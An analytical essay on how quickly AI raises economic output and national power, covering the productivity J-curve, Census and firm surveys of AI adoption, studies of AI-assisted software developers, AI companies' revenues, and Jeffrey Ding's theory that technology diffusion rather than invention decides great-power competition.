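Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the J-curve as a problem of measurement, but adopting a technology can also disrupt production and reduce true output. If the economy in the example had produced only 92 in its first year while investing 5, its true output would have fallen by 3. McElheran, Yang and colleagues, including Brynjolfsson, found losses of this kind among American manufacturers in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025).

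They worked with the US Census Bureau on two surveys, both of which predate ChatGPT. One asked factory managers in 2021 whether they used AI in six areas, including quality control and equipment maintenance, and which technologies they used, such as machine vision. The other asked firms about AI in 2017, and the researchers linked it to census records for about 55,000 manufacturing firms.

In the raw 2021 data, factories that used AI looked more productive. The advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for size and industry. After they also adjusted for management, age, equipment and other technology, a factory whose AI use was one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between factories, was 1.33 percent less productive. Comparing firms with themselves between 2012 and 2017 linked AI use to a productivity loss of about 2 percent.

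They also tried to isolate the effect of AI by using differences in expertise. Factories whose managers reported a lack of AI expertise used less AI, and the researchers argue that this expertise otherwise has little to do with how well a factory runs. By this method, the same increase in AI use cut productivity by about 44 percent and profits by about $11 million, roughly the average factory's entire profit. The estimate applies to factories that would not have adopted AI without the expertise, about 3 percent of the sample. These factories were less digitised than average, so they probably had worse data to train AI on.

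McElheran and colleagues do not present the 44 percent loss as an estimate of what AI does to factories in general, and it is hard to believe as one. In the abstract of the Census Bureau version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, they claimed "causal evidence" for the J-curve, but in the December 2025 text they say that they are not trying to produce definitive causal estimates. Their methods give vastly different estimates of the loss, but all of them show one. They also found signs of disruption inside the factories, where AI use led to more half-finished goods in stock, more industrial robots and fewer workers.

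Factories at least 25 years old accounted for most or all of the productivity loss. Many of them dropped management practices that had worked well, such as letting shop-floor staff review performance figures and making sure they knew the production targets. The researchers calculate that dropping these practices explains about half of the loss at older factories. Firms that were trying to enter new markets or launch new products lost less productivity, but firms that competed on low cost did not.

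Firms that were using AI by 2017 and survived until 2021 grew faster than other firms in sales, employment and output per worker. Higher AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8 percent, while employment in the sector as a whole fell by 1.5 percent. Among younger factories, it was associated with about 2 percent more growth in output per worker. Older firms gained less.

This is evidence of an upturn, but only among firms that survived. A firm that adopted AI badly and closed in 2019 does not appear in the growth figures, so they probably overstate the average return to adopting AI. The researchers also do not know what year each firm adopted AI, so they cannot say how long the dip lasted. The 2026 version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* also finds early losses followed by medium-term gains.

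Struggling factories may also have been more likely to turn to AI, which would make its effects look worse than they are. In the 2025 paper, some measures of earlier performance were slightly lower at factories that went on to use more AI. But a companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), found that earlier productivity did not predict AI use, so earlier struggles are unlikely to explain the whole loss.

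Tambe, Hitt and colleagues (2019), in *IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital*, found a different sign of delay. In the recent wave of AI, investors placed a high value on firms using AI, even though those firms had not yet shown any rise in revenue or productivity. The researchers infer that investors expected large returns later. Investors can be wrong, so this shows that the market expected a J-curve, not that the gains came.

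These studies mostly concern machine vision, prediction software and similar systems. Factories have to rearrange their production lines to use such systems, which is much harder than starting to use a chatbot. Language models may therefore cause a shallower dip in productivity. They may also bring smaller gains if firms use them without reorganising.

### Does the J-curve rule out a quick advantage?

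Measured productivity lags for as long as uncounted investment grows fast enough, which could be three months or thirty years. The J-curve equation does not set this period, and the three-year wait in the example is an assumption. A critic of the race argument therefore cannot use the equation alone to show that the first state to build AGI would spend so long paying for reorganisation that its rivals could catch up. The equation also does not limit the size of the eventual gain. A 12 percent rise in output would not let one state dominate another even if it came overnight, but advocates of a race expect much more than 12 percent.

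Statistics are also a poor guide to whether a state is about to gain. In year 3 of the example, a foreign intelligence agency would see flat output and productivity, a year before measured output jumped by almost 18 percent. Weak productivity figures today are therefore weak evidence against a large gain from AI, though they are not evidence for one, since a technology that never raises productivity would produce the same flat figures in its early years.

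Syverson roughly estimated how much AI investment the statistics might be missing. He took a forecast that Australia would spend $1.9 billion on AI in 2022 and assumed that each dollar came with five dollars of uncounted investment. That would make the economy about 0.4 percent larger than the official figure. He thinks AI spending before 2020 was probably too small to affect national statistics. Spending has since grown a great deal, but his figures do not suggest that a large AI boom was already hidden in the accounts.

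For a government in a conflict, the measured figure may be more useful. The uncounted 5 a year is real output, but it consists of things like training and new procedures, which a state cannot use to supply an army. A state that is reorganising has 95 to draw on, while a rival that puts off reorganising has 100. If war came in year 2, the state that moved first would be slightly weaker.

#### Different lags for different technologies

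The length of the lag varies between technologies and with how researchers measure it. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, steam took nearly 50 years to show up in American productivity statistics, and the slump after the electric motor and the internal combustion engine lasted 25 years, with faster growth from 1915. David's figure for electricity is nearly 40 years because he counts from Edison's first generating station. For computers, Syverson instead measures their share of business equipment, which took more than 25 years from the invention of the integrated circuit to level off at about 5 percent.

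These cases make a lag of several decades look normal for a whole economy. If AI took ten years, it would be the fastest of the group, but three or four cases are too few to rule that out.

#### Leading firms and chosen sectors

Some factories seem to have benefited from electricity about two decades before the gains appeared in national productivity figures. Devine describes a 1901 meeting of engineers at which a Columbia University professor summarised reports from manufacturers that had electrified. Many had raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The United States Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into its existing building. These were the adopters' own estimates and may have been generous.

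Large factories probably switched to electricity first. Syverson notes that more than half of American manufacturing establishments had no electricity in 1919. Yet by 1920 electricity was the main source of power for factory machinery, so the factories that had switched must have used much more power than the rest.

A state that wanted a military advantage could concentrate money, engineers and political attention on a few sectors, such as missile production or shipbuilding. If those sectors made up 5 percent of the economy, doubling their output would raise the total by only 5 percent, which might barely show in national productivity figures. This seriously weakens any argument that slow economic growth implies slow military growth. Tambe and colleagues found that a small group of "superstar" firms owned a disproportionate share of the intangible capital connected with information technology.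 A government could start with firms like these, which have already done much of the reorganisation.

But concentration would not remove the dip. McElheran and colleagues found the worst losses at old factories with established routines, and many arms manufacturers fit that description. A government that reorganised them in a hurry might get fewer missiles for the first few years, just when it feared a rival most. It could build new factories instead, as some firms did in the 1890s to take advantage of electric motors, but it would have to wait for them to be built. The superstar firms' know-how also may not transfer, since procedures that suit a search engine or an online shop do not necessarily help to build submarines.

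An early start may also lose its value. Tambe and colleagues found that intangible capital related to information technology seemed to be depreciating faster as AI spread. If AI methods keep changing, a state that reorganises first may have to do it again a few years later, while a state that starts late can avoid one of those reorganisations.

#### The next lag

Historians can measure the lag for electricity only because they know when the gains arrived, which nobody knew in 1900. Some causes of the delay were specific to that period. In 1891 a large factory could still run its machines more cheaply with steam, because the new electricity companies could not supply enough power at a low price. Putting a motor on every machine also required five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving the same machines in a group. An office that wants to use a language model already has computers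 and an internet connection, so it avoids most of that expense. But it has to find out when the system is wrong and decide who is responsible for its mistakes, problems that factory owners did not have with motors.

David, in *Computer and Dynamo*, stressed that the move from one technology to another is contingent and path-dependent. His history gives good reason to doubt that rapid progress in AI research will quickly raise output everywhere, but it is weak evidence that AI will take 40 years. Electric motors took that long because of the price of power, the design of existing buildings and the time managers needed to learn what motors were good for. Forecasting AI's effect on output requires estimating the equivalent delays one by one. Studies of firms that adopted language models after 2022 would be the most useful evidence, provided researchers record when each firm started.

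## How widely AI is used and what it has yielded

Several groups have studied firms that adopted language models after 2022, and at least one recorded the month each worker started. Most of the evidence is American, and much of it consists of people's own estimates of what they do and gain.

### How many people use AI, and for how long

The main official figures on firms' use of AI come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million, reaching each firm once every twelve weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) traces how the question has changed. Until mid-November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in "producing goods or services" during the last two weeks. A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no. The Bureau now asks about "any of its business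 functions". Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12 percent answered yes in September 2025 and about 30 percent in February 2026. Much of that increase probably comes from the new wording, so the figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

The share of all firms reporting AI use on the new question rose from 17.3 percent in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the two weeks ending 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Census results by the consultant Kent Applied. The Bureau then changed the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with the president's order on the name. The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new term does not seem to have confused many firms.

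If the share of American firms using AI kept growing by about 8 percentage points a year, it would reach half by late 2029. This linear forecast is crude, but AI is spreading fast compared with electricity, which most American manufacturing establishments still lacked in 1919. AI is also much easier to adopt, since a firm counts as a user if it has used AI once in two weeks.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. That figure counts a two-person shop and a national bank equally. Weighted by employment, the share was 32 percent. Individuals report more use than firms do. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey in which about 41 percent of respondents used generative AI for work in November 2025. OpenAI told investors a year later that ChatGPT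 had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users.

There are far fewer figures on how much time people spend with AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 percent of firms used AI and that more than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Small firms show a similar gap between trying AI and relying on it. In an August 2026 Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 alumni of its small-business programme, 86 percent used AI but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*,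 2026). These owners chose to join a business course, so they are probably keener than most.

Hours of use are a better measure than the number of people who have tried AI, but they are becoming less reliable. A programmer can spend two minutes giving an agent a task that takes it an hour. As agents spread, AI could do many times more work while people spend the same amount of time using it.

### What software developers produce

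If AI is raising output anywhere, it should be in software, where people adopted it early and use it heavily. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output per engineer within a year, measured in merged pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that have been reviewed and added to the product. The company did not limit staff spending on AI tools.

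By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Other changes at the company may explain some of the rise, so researchers compared each developer with their own earlier months and with coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same month. They estimated the gain from AI at 1.46 times. Two other methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14 and 18 percent, and neither estimate was statistically significant at the usual level.

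Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and, with practice, had roughly doubled nine months later. The researchers looked for signs that developers had gamed the target, for example by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

Code reviewers could not keep up as the company's pull requests tripled and the number of reviewers rose by only half. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share they commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent. The company turned to automated reviewers, which covered about 84 percent of pull requests by the end. Developers did not reverse changes more often than before, so there was no sudden drop in quality, but this measure would miss code that is harder to maintain.

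He and his colleagues regard their result as an upper bound on what a typical firm would gain, because this company was so eager and spent so freely. AI raised output by only 12 percent in code collections that the company had started before 2022, compared with 44 percent in newer ones, and the 12 percent estimate is too uncertain to rule out no gain. This favours the normal-technology view, because many large organisations run on old software. The timing is less favourable to that view, because the company reached its target in ten months and its output rose for most of that period. The upper bound also matters more than the average in a race between states, because a government in a hurry would try to copy the best case.

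In their argument about software engineers, Narayanan and Kapoor use the GitHub study *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (May 2026), by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

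| What developers produced | Output after adopting AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a "weak-link" model, in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How much the final output rises depends on how easily one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when the inputs are interchangeable and close to zero when each is useless without the other. The researchers estimate it at 0.25. For a single stage, the standard formula is then:

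Q = [a × X⁻³ + (1 − a) × H⁻³]^(−1/3)

Here Q is the stage's output, X is the work arriving from the previous stage, H is human effort, and a is the weight on X. The elasticity of 0.25 gives the exponent, (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. Suppose a is one half and X, H, and Q all start at 1. If AI doubles X and H stays at 1, Q rises to 1.21. If AI increases X without limit, the first term vanishes and Q approaches 1.26. Under these assumptions, extra code cannot raise this stage's output by more than 26 percent unless people do more or the stage needs less human effort.

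The researchers also checked whether people were using the new software by tracking new programs in the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a software download site. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of these marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, but the data are not enough to tell which.

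Demirer and colleagues do not measure software that firms write for themselves, which never reaches an app store, and this omission could be large. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 32 percent of respondents worked for organisations that had decided against buying some software because they could build it with AI agents. Some of the missing output may therefore be inside firms, where it would show up as lower spending on software.

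### Profits and jobs

McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, the share who said their firm was deploying AI agents at scale rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year. The share of all respondents who attributed any operating profit to AI stayed at 37 percent. The share who said AI had a significant effect and contributed at least 5 percent of profit also did not change, at about 6 percent. Yet 80 percent said AI had made them personally more productive. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it had little reason to understate the gains.

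These figures count firms and do not measure the size of their gains. A company whose share of profits from AI grew from 1 to 4 percent would be in the 37 percent both years. The flat line therefore shows that the benefits had not reached many more firms, but it is weaker evidence that the firms already benefiting had stopped gaining.

Executives in the four-country survey reported even less. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three. Firms have become good at predicting whether they will use AI. TechInformed (2026), summarising a paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that in late 2025 just over 20 percent of firms expected to use it within six months, and just over 21 percent did. Firms have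 been worse at predicting its effect on jobs. In 2025, 32 percent of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and about half that share reported a year later that it had. The share expecting cuts is now 39 percent.

The best-known evidence of harm to workers comes from the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who treat young employees as an early warning. In an August 2026 update, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, though they saw no widespread displacement. Critics point out that at about the time ChatGPT appeared, interest rates rose and technology firms cut back after hiring too many people in the pandemic. The economists' original 2025 paper compared workers within the same firm, which controls for shocks to a firm as a whole but not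 for a shock that fell mainly on junior programmers.

The Stanford result is compatible with the executives' answers, because a manager who leaves junior posts unfilled has not dismissed anyone and may report no effect on employment. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84 percent of the owners who used AI reported no change in staff because of it, 6 percent had cut jobs and 5 percent had added some. If AI is reducing employment, it is so far because employers are hiring less, as seems to be the case for software engineers.

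### Revenue

AI companies' sales have grown much faster than their customers' profits. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and OpenAI's main rival, filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. The filing lists revenue of $386 million in 2024, about $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). First-half revenue was 14 times that of a year earlier, and third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion.

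The filing also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge caused by a rise in the company's own valuation. The loss from running the business was $693 million. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly three times the figure a year earlier, according to one unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). PYMNTS puts OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter at $10.9 billion.

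Press reports often quote a "run rate" instead, which scales up recent revenue to a full year. Run rates are unaudited and can mislead. In *Scoop*, an Axios report of 29 September by Mills (2026), sources put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives about $50 billion for the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, which conflicts with the Axios figure. Anthropic left its run rate blank in its IPO filing, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

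AI companies' revenue can grow much faster than their customers' output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Anthropic's coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. The tool's cost per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold. The tool may still be a bargain, since $856 is a small part of a programmer's monthly salary. But if other customers resemble this one, Anthropic's sales could grow twentyfold while its customers' output less than doubles.

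The totals are also small relative to the American economy. At their third-quarter pace, OpenAI and Anthropic together would sell about $108 billion a year, about a third of 1 percent of that economy's roughly $30 trillion. The comparison is rough because both companies sell abroad and the two count revenue differently.

### The same record, read two ways

People who hold the normal-technology view see a great deal of AI activity but few matching outcomes. Developers write 17 times as much code but release only 30 percent more software. More large firms deploy agents, but the number reporting a profit from them has not risen. More than two thirds of executives use AI regularly, for about twenty minutes a working day. People who hold this view would expect roughly this pattern early in the spread of a general-purpose technology, while firms are still spending money on reorganisation.

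In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) finds that view persuasive on the economy. He notes that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and radiologists, whose jobs once looked vulnerable, were still growing in number and earning more. He is less confident about the risks, and asks what would happen if AI began to improve itself. Average growth is weak evidence for either side because the AI industry is still too small to move the national figures much.

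Advocates of the rapid-takeoff view put more weight on revenue. Few companies have ever grown as fast as Anthropic at its size, and its customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September 2026, according to Kahawatungu. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from more than 140 percent in the second quarter to about 47 percent in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator worried about AI risk, expects growth to speed up again. Even at 47 percent a quarter, revenue would more than quadruple in a year.

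They also think people use only a small part of what AI can already do. Mowshowitz quotes Samuel Hammond, who calls diffusion "still incredibly early", with about half of the 500 largest American companies adopting AI and spending very little on it. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, reports meeting firms in the top 100 that have no coding agents at all. On this view, large gains will come as firms catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all these observations, because their theory predicts a gap between capability and use. The two sides disagree about how fast that gap will close.

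AI companies are now trying to speed up adoption themselves. Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor and former governor of India's central bank, writes in Mint that mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly, and that his own bank still lacks a chatbot that can sort out a failed transfer. He adds that Anthropic has launched a joint venture, Ode, which places its engineers inside companies outside the technology industry. If these engineers can do in months the reorganisation that would otherwise take firms years, the normal-technology forecast that adoption will take decades becomes doubtful. If outside help works, the number of firms reporting profits from AI and the gain in older software should both rise early.

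In the GitHub data, autocomplete raised releases by about 10 percent, and agents working alongside developers raised them by about 20 percent. The better tool produced a larger gain in finished software, as the rapid-takeoff view predicts. But autocomplete raised lines of code by 228 percent and the agents by 741 percent, so each extra release required more extra code with agents than with autocomplete. Two data points are too few to fit a trend.

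### Systems far more capable than today's

All these figures describe products on sale by 2026, mostly used by people who direct them and check their work. The estimate of 0.25 for the elasticity of substitution depends on this arrangement, in which AI produces more code and people still review and release it. A system that could decide what to build, test it and take responsibility for the result would remove the human stage and with it the formula's ceiling. Demirer and colleagues write that the constraint may loosen if AI can take over later stages.

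National averages would also miss the place where a jump is most likely to begin. If an AI laboratory doubled the speed of its own research, the Census Bureau would still count it as one firm that uses AI. The bureau surveys businesses, so it would record nothing about an intelligence agency or an army. Revenue would not be a reliable warning either. Anthropic's revenue could grow tenfold because it sold the same coding tool to more firms, while a laboratory that kept its best model for its own research would earn nothing from it directly.

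## Spread across the economy as the source of national power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that past industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread general-purpose technologies most widely through their economies, even when other countries had made the breakthroughs. His account conflicts with the race argument's assumption that the state with the most capable AI will also gain the most power from it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite him in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, and his theory supports their view that America's lasting advantage over China lies in adoption.

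### Two theories of technology and power

Ding argues against leading-sector theory, which historians such as Paul Kennedy popularised, according to a review of Ding's book by the IMF (2024). On this theory, each industrial revolution creates a few fast-growing new industries, and the country that dominates them first gains something like a monopoly, which it uses to overtake its rivals. A government that believes this will spend heavily on research, train a small number of outstanding scientists and try to stop its best inventions from leaking abroad. People who argue for an AI race reason similarly but expect a much faster and larger advantage.

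Ding thinks no single country can monopolise innovation in a field as broad as electricity or AI, so several advanced countries will have the technology at roughly the same time. They gain little from it until their industries have reorganised, which he says has often taken four or five decades in an interview with Schneider, *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*. The country that reorganises fastest has higher productivity growth for long enough that its economy becomes the largest and most efficient. It can then convert that economic strength into military strength.

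Countries adapt at different speeds for many reasons, including the power of established industries to resist change. Ding concentrates on education, especially training large numbers of competent engineers. In The New Bazaar's podcast interview *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), he explains that engineering disciplines turn scattered experience into standard methods. A firm with no brilliant staff can then follow an established procedure to adapt, say, a language model to its own industry. Earlier disciplines developed in the same way, with mechanical engineering growing up around machinery, electrical engineering around electricity and computer science around the computer.

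Ding and Allan Dafoe have extended the theory to armed forces. They argue that general-purpose technologies have broad but delayed effects on warfare, and give an advantage to militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology.

### Three industrial revolutions

Ding's account of the first industrial revolution gives more weight to the slow spread of iron machinery through the rest of the British economy than to cotton textiles, the fastest-growing new industry and the focus of the usual story. Though slow, this spread was faster than in France or the Netherlands. British inventors had no clear advantage, since France was also producing many of the major breakthroughs, but Britain had more people with a working knowledge of applied mechanics. Mechanics' institutes held evening lectures, and trade associations put engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs.

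In the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers used to make sewing machines, bicycles and other goods. The best American chemistry students still went to Germany for their doctorates, but land-grant universities, which the states had founded with federal help, trained mechanical engineers across the country. The productivity surge from electrifying factories came too late to explain the American rise.

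In the third case, the country that dominated the new industries failed to overtake the leader. By the 1980s Japanese firms were beating American ones in consumer electronics, cars and important semiconductor components, and Japan's productivity had reached 85 to 95 percent of the American level, depending on the measure. Japan then stalled, and Ding's explanation is that computers spread less widely there, especially in services, because Japan trained too few software engineers. Its education ministry controlled the curriculum and favoured a few centres of excellence, whereas American universities could design their own courses, and the United States attracted many foreign engineers.

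Leading-sector theory fails this test, but computers are only one of several plausible explanations for Japan's slump. In a roundtable on the book, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), David Kang argues that Japan's population was too small for it to match the United States. He also blames Japanese complacency, as successive governments put off economic reforms. Ding replies that he compares productivity as well as size, and that Japan's economy reached 71 percent of America's. That is a good answer on population but not on the missing reforms, and Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to the stagnation.

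### The statistical test

Three cases are too few to separate the effect of engineering education from other differences between the countries, so Ding added a statistical chapter that examines, across many more cases, whether countries with better training in software engineering adopted computers more widely. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two other contributors to the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, think the chapter shows how well the theory applies beyond the great powers.

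The test covers the first half of the theory, that training leads to adoption. It can't show that wide adoption makes a country more powerful than its rivals, because such shifts in power are too rare for statistical analysis, so Ding relies on the historical cases for that step. Even the link from training to adoption is hard to establish, since rich countries can afford both universities and computers, and firms that already use computers create demand for people who understand them.

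Generative AI use follows a similar pattern. In *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI*, a presentation of World Bank research, Liu and Wang report that visits to AI tools per internet user are highest in rich countries and closely track income per person. The main predictors of adoption are internet infrastructure, the size of the service sector and English proficiency. These findings are compatible with Ding's emphasis on skills, though visiting a chatbot requires far less training than reorganising a factory. The advantage of speaking English may shrink as models improve in other languages.

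### China's innovation and diffusion

Ding distinguishes a country's innovation capacity, its ability to produce new technology, from its diffusion capacity, its ability to get technology into wide use. The usual rankings of scientific power mostly measure innovation, because they count research spending, leading scientists and highly cited patents. A measure of diffusion would track whether new methods spread from the best laboratories and firms to the small and medium-sized ones.

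The Soviet Union spent heavily on research, had many scientists with doctorates, and launched the first satellite, but it was poor at spreading technology through its economy. In a 1969 report that Ding cites, the CIA judged that the planned economy lacked the quick, almost biological processes by which technology spreads elsewhere. Soviet firms were slow to adopt computers, and productivity stagnated. However, the Soviet case also partly supports the argument for a race, because a state with poor diffusion was still able to build the weapons it most wanted and remained a dangerous rival for decades.

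In a 2023 paper, Ding concluded that China had a similar "diffusion deficit" and was "far from being an S&T [science and technology] superpower". In his book he finds China rising fast in research spending, publications and patents but well behind the United States in software engineering education and in companies' use of digital technology. He thinks China's success with electric vehicles may resemble Japan's with electronics, in that one industry excels while other sectors lag. China's economy is about 65 percent the size of America's, and the gap in efficiency is wider.

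More recent evidence comes from software. In *Who is using AI to code*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to more than 30 million code changes by 160,097 developers on GitHub. According to *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*, a press release from the Complexity Science Hub, which led the study, AI wrote 29 percent of new code in the United States by early 2025, compared with 12 percent in China. The American share had been about 5 percent in 2022. India started slowly but was catching up quickly.

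This is a large gap in the direction Ding predicted, but the data cover one language on one American website, whose users may not be representative of Chinese programmers. Chinese developers could also have started using AI much more since early 2025. The study's findings on skill are more useful for his theory. Daniotti and colleagues found that less experienced programmers used AI most, but experienced ones made nearly all the productivity gains. If the same is true elsewhere in the economy, a country with many skilled engineers will get more out of the same model.

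China's long-run record fits less well. Kang points out that, by a figure in Ding's own book, gains in total factor productivity accounted for 78 percent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007. Much of those gains must have come from adopting technology that already existed abroad, which is diffusion. Some came from farm workers moving to cities, where they produced more, so the figure overstates China's skill at adoption. Still, a country that grew this way for three decades is unlikely to be generally bad at adopting new technology.

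### When a later start wins

Suppose one state, the leader, gets a powerful model at month 0 and its economy needs 60 months to reorganise around it. A rival gets an equally good model at month 4 but needs only 36 months. The rival benefits at month 40, 20 months before the leader, even though the leader got its model first.

Now suppose that AI does most of the reorganising itself, so both states need only 6 months. The leader benefits at month 6 and the rival at month 10, and the leader's four-month head start carries over in full. In general, if the leader needs A months to reorganise, the rival needs B, and the leader got the model d months earlier, the leader benefits first whenever:

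A − B < d

The left side is how much longer the leader takes to reorganise than the rival, which in the first case is 24 months against a head start of 4. The rival benefits first only if this difference is greater than the leader's head start. Long delays alone do not favour the rival. If both states needed 60 months, the leader would still benefit first.

AI could also speed up reorganisation without making the two states equally fast. The table shows the result if AI shortens both original times by the same factor.

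| Speed of reorganisation | Leader needs | Rival needs | Leader benefits | Rival benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 months | 36 months | Month 60 | Month 40 |
| 5 times faster | 12 months | 7.2 months | Month 12 | Month 11.2 |
| 6 times faster | 10 months | 6 months | Month 10 | Month 10 |
| 10 times faster | 6 months | 3.6 months | Month 6 | Month 7.6 |

The rival stays ahead until the speed-up reaches a factor of six. A race advocate who accepts that countries differ this much must therefore believe that AI will cut five years of reorganisation to less than ten months. Someone who expects AI to work like a remote employee may well believe this, but Ding does not. In The New Bazaar interview, he considers the possibility that AI will improve itself, but says commercial use will be "a little messier than that", because people will still have to monitor and deploy the systems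 and organisations will still have to adapt.

If AI can do the work of the engineers who adapt a technology to each industry, it also removes the difference between countries that matters most in Ding's theory. A state with few trained engineers could run thousands of artificial ones. States would still differ in other ways, such as how much computing power they have for running AI and how willing their companies are to give AI access to their records.

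Both states in the example also wait for the powerful model before they start preparing to use it. In practice, a government can train people, clean up data and settle legal questions while using weaker models. A leader that had already done half the work would benefit at month 30, ten months before a rival that had done none.

According to Ding's evidence, the United States is ahead in adoption as well as in models. If the United States got a model at month 0 and took 36 months to adopt it, while China got it at month 4 and took 60, Americans would benefit at month 36 and the Chinese at month 64. The American lead would grow from four months to 28 without any further effort to widen it. Ding's theory predicts American failure only if the United States loses its lead in adoption.

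Benefiting first is also not a decisive advantage in itself. The leader in the second case is the only one to gain for four months. To make that advantage decisive, it has to do something in that time that the rival cannot later undo. The historical winners Ding describes became dominant by growing faster than their rivals for decades.

### An adoption agenda

Critics of the race argument want governments to help the economy reorganise around AI. Ding wants more people who can apply existing models to particular businesses, even if they could not build one. In Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he recommends community colleges and skill certificates as routes into this work. He also suggests giving smaller firms and ordinary universities access to computing power, and mentions vouchers that would help small companies learn from leading ones. He thinks the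 United States harms itself when it turns away Chinese students, because they add to its supply of AI engineers.

Narayanan and Kapoor make broader proposals in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They want governments to invest in things that become more valuable as automation increases, such as AI literacy, training, a reliable electricity grid and open government data. Private firms tend to underinvest in these because everyone shares the benefits. They also want the state to compensate people who lose work to automation, which may be necessary for adoption as well as fair. Schneider worries that if change comes too fast, voters or threatened industries could push for laws that block it.

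Regulation can speed up adoption when firms are unsure what the law allows. Narayanan and Kapoor give two American examples. The ESIGN Act of 2000 made electronic signatures and records legally valid, which helped people trust online transactions. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration set rules for small drones, and the number of registered drones and certified pilots then rose quickly. Neither example isolates the effect of regulation, because online shopping was growing before 2000 and drones were getting cheaper and better while the rules took effect. But it is plausible that clear rules speed up adoption, particularly where a firm doesn't know whether it or its supplier would be liable for an AI system's mistake.

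Badly designed rules can slow the spread of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor object to laws that label a whole field, such as insurance or hiring, as high-risk, because an insurer may use AI for low-risk tasks such as reading scanned forms as well as for rejecting claims. They also object to rules that classify decisions only as automated or not automated. Under such rules, a company with an effective way to supervise AI without checking every decision would face the same burden as one with no supervision, so companies would have less reason to develop such methods.

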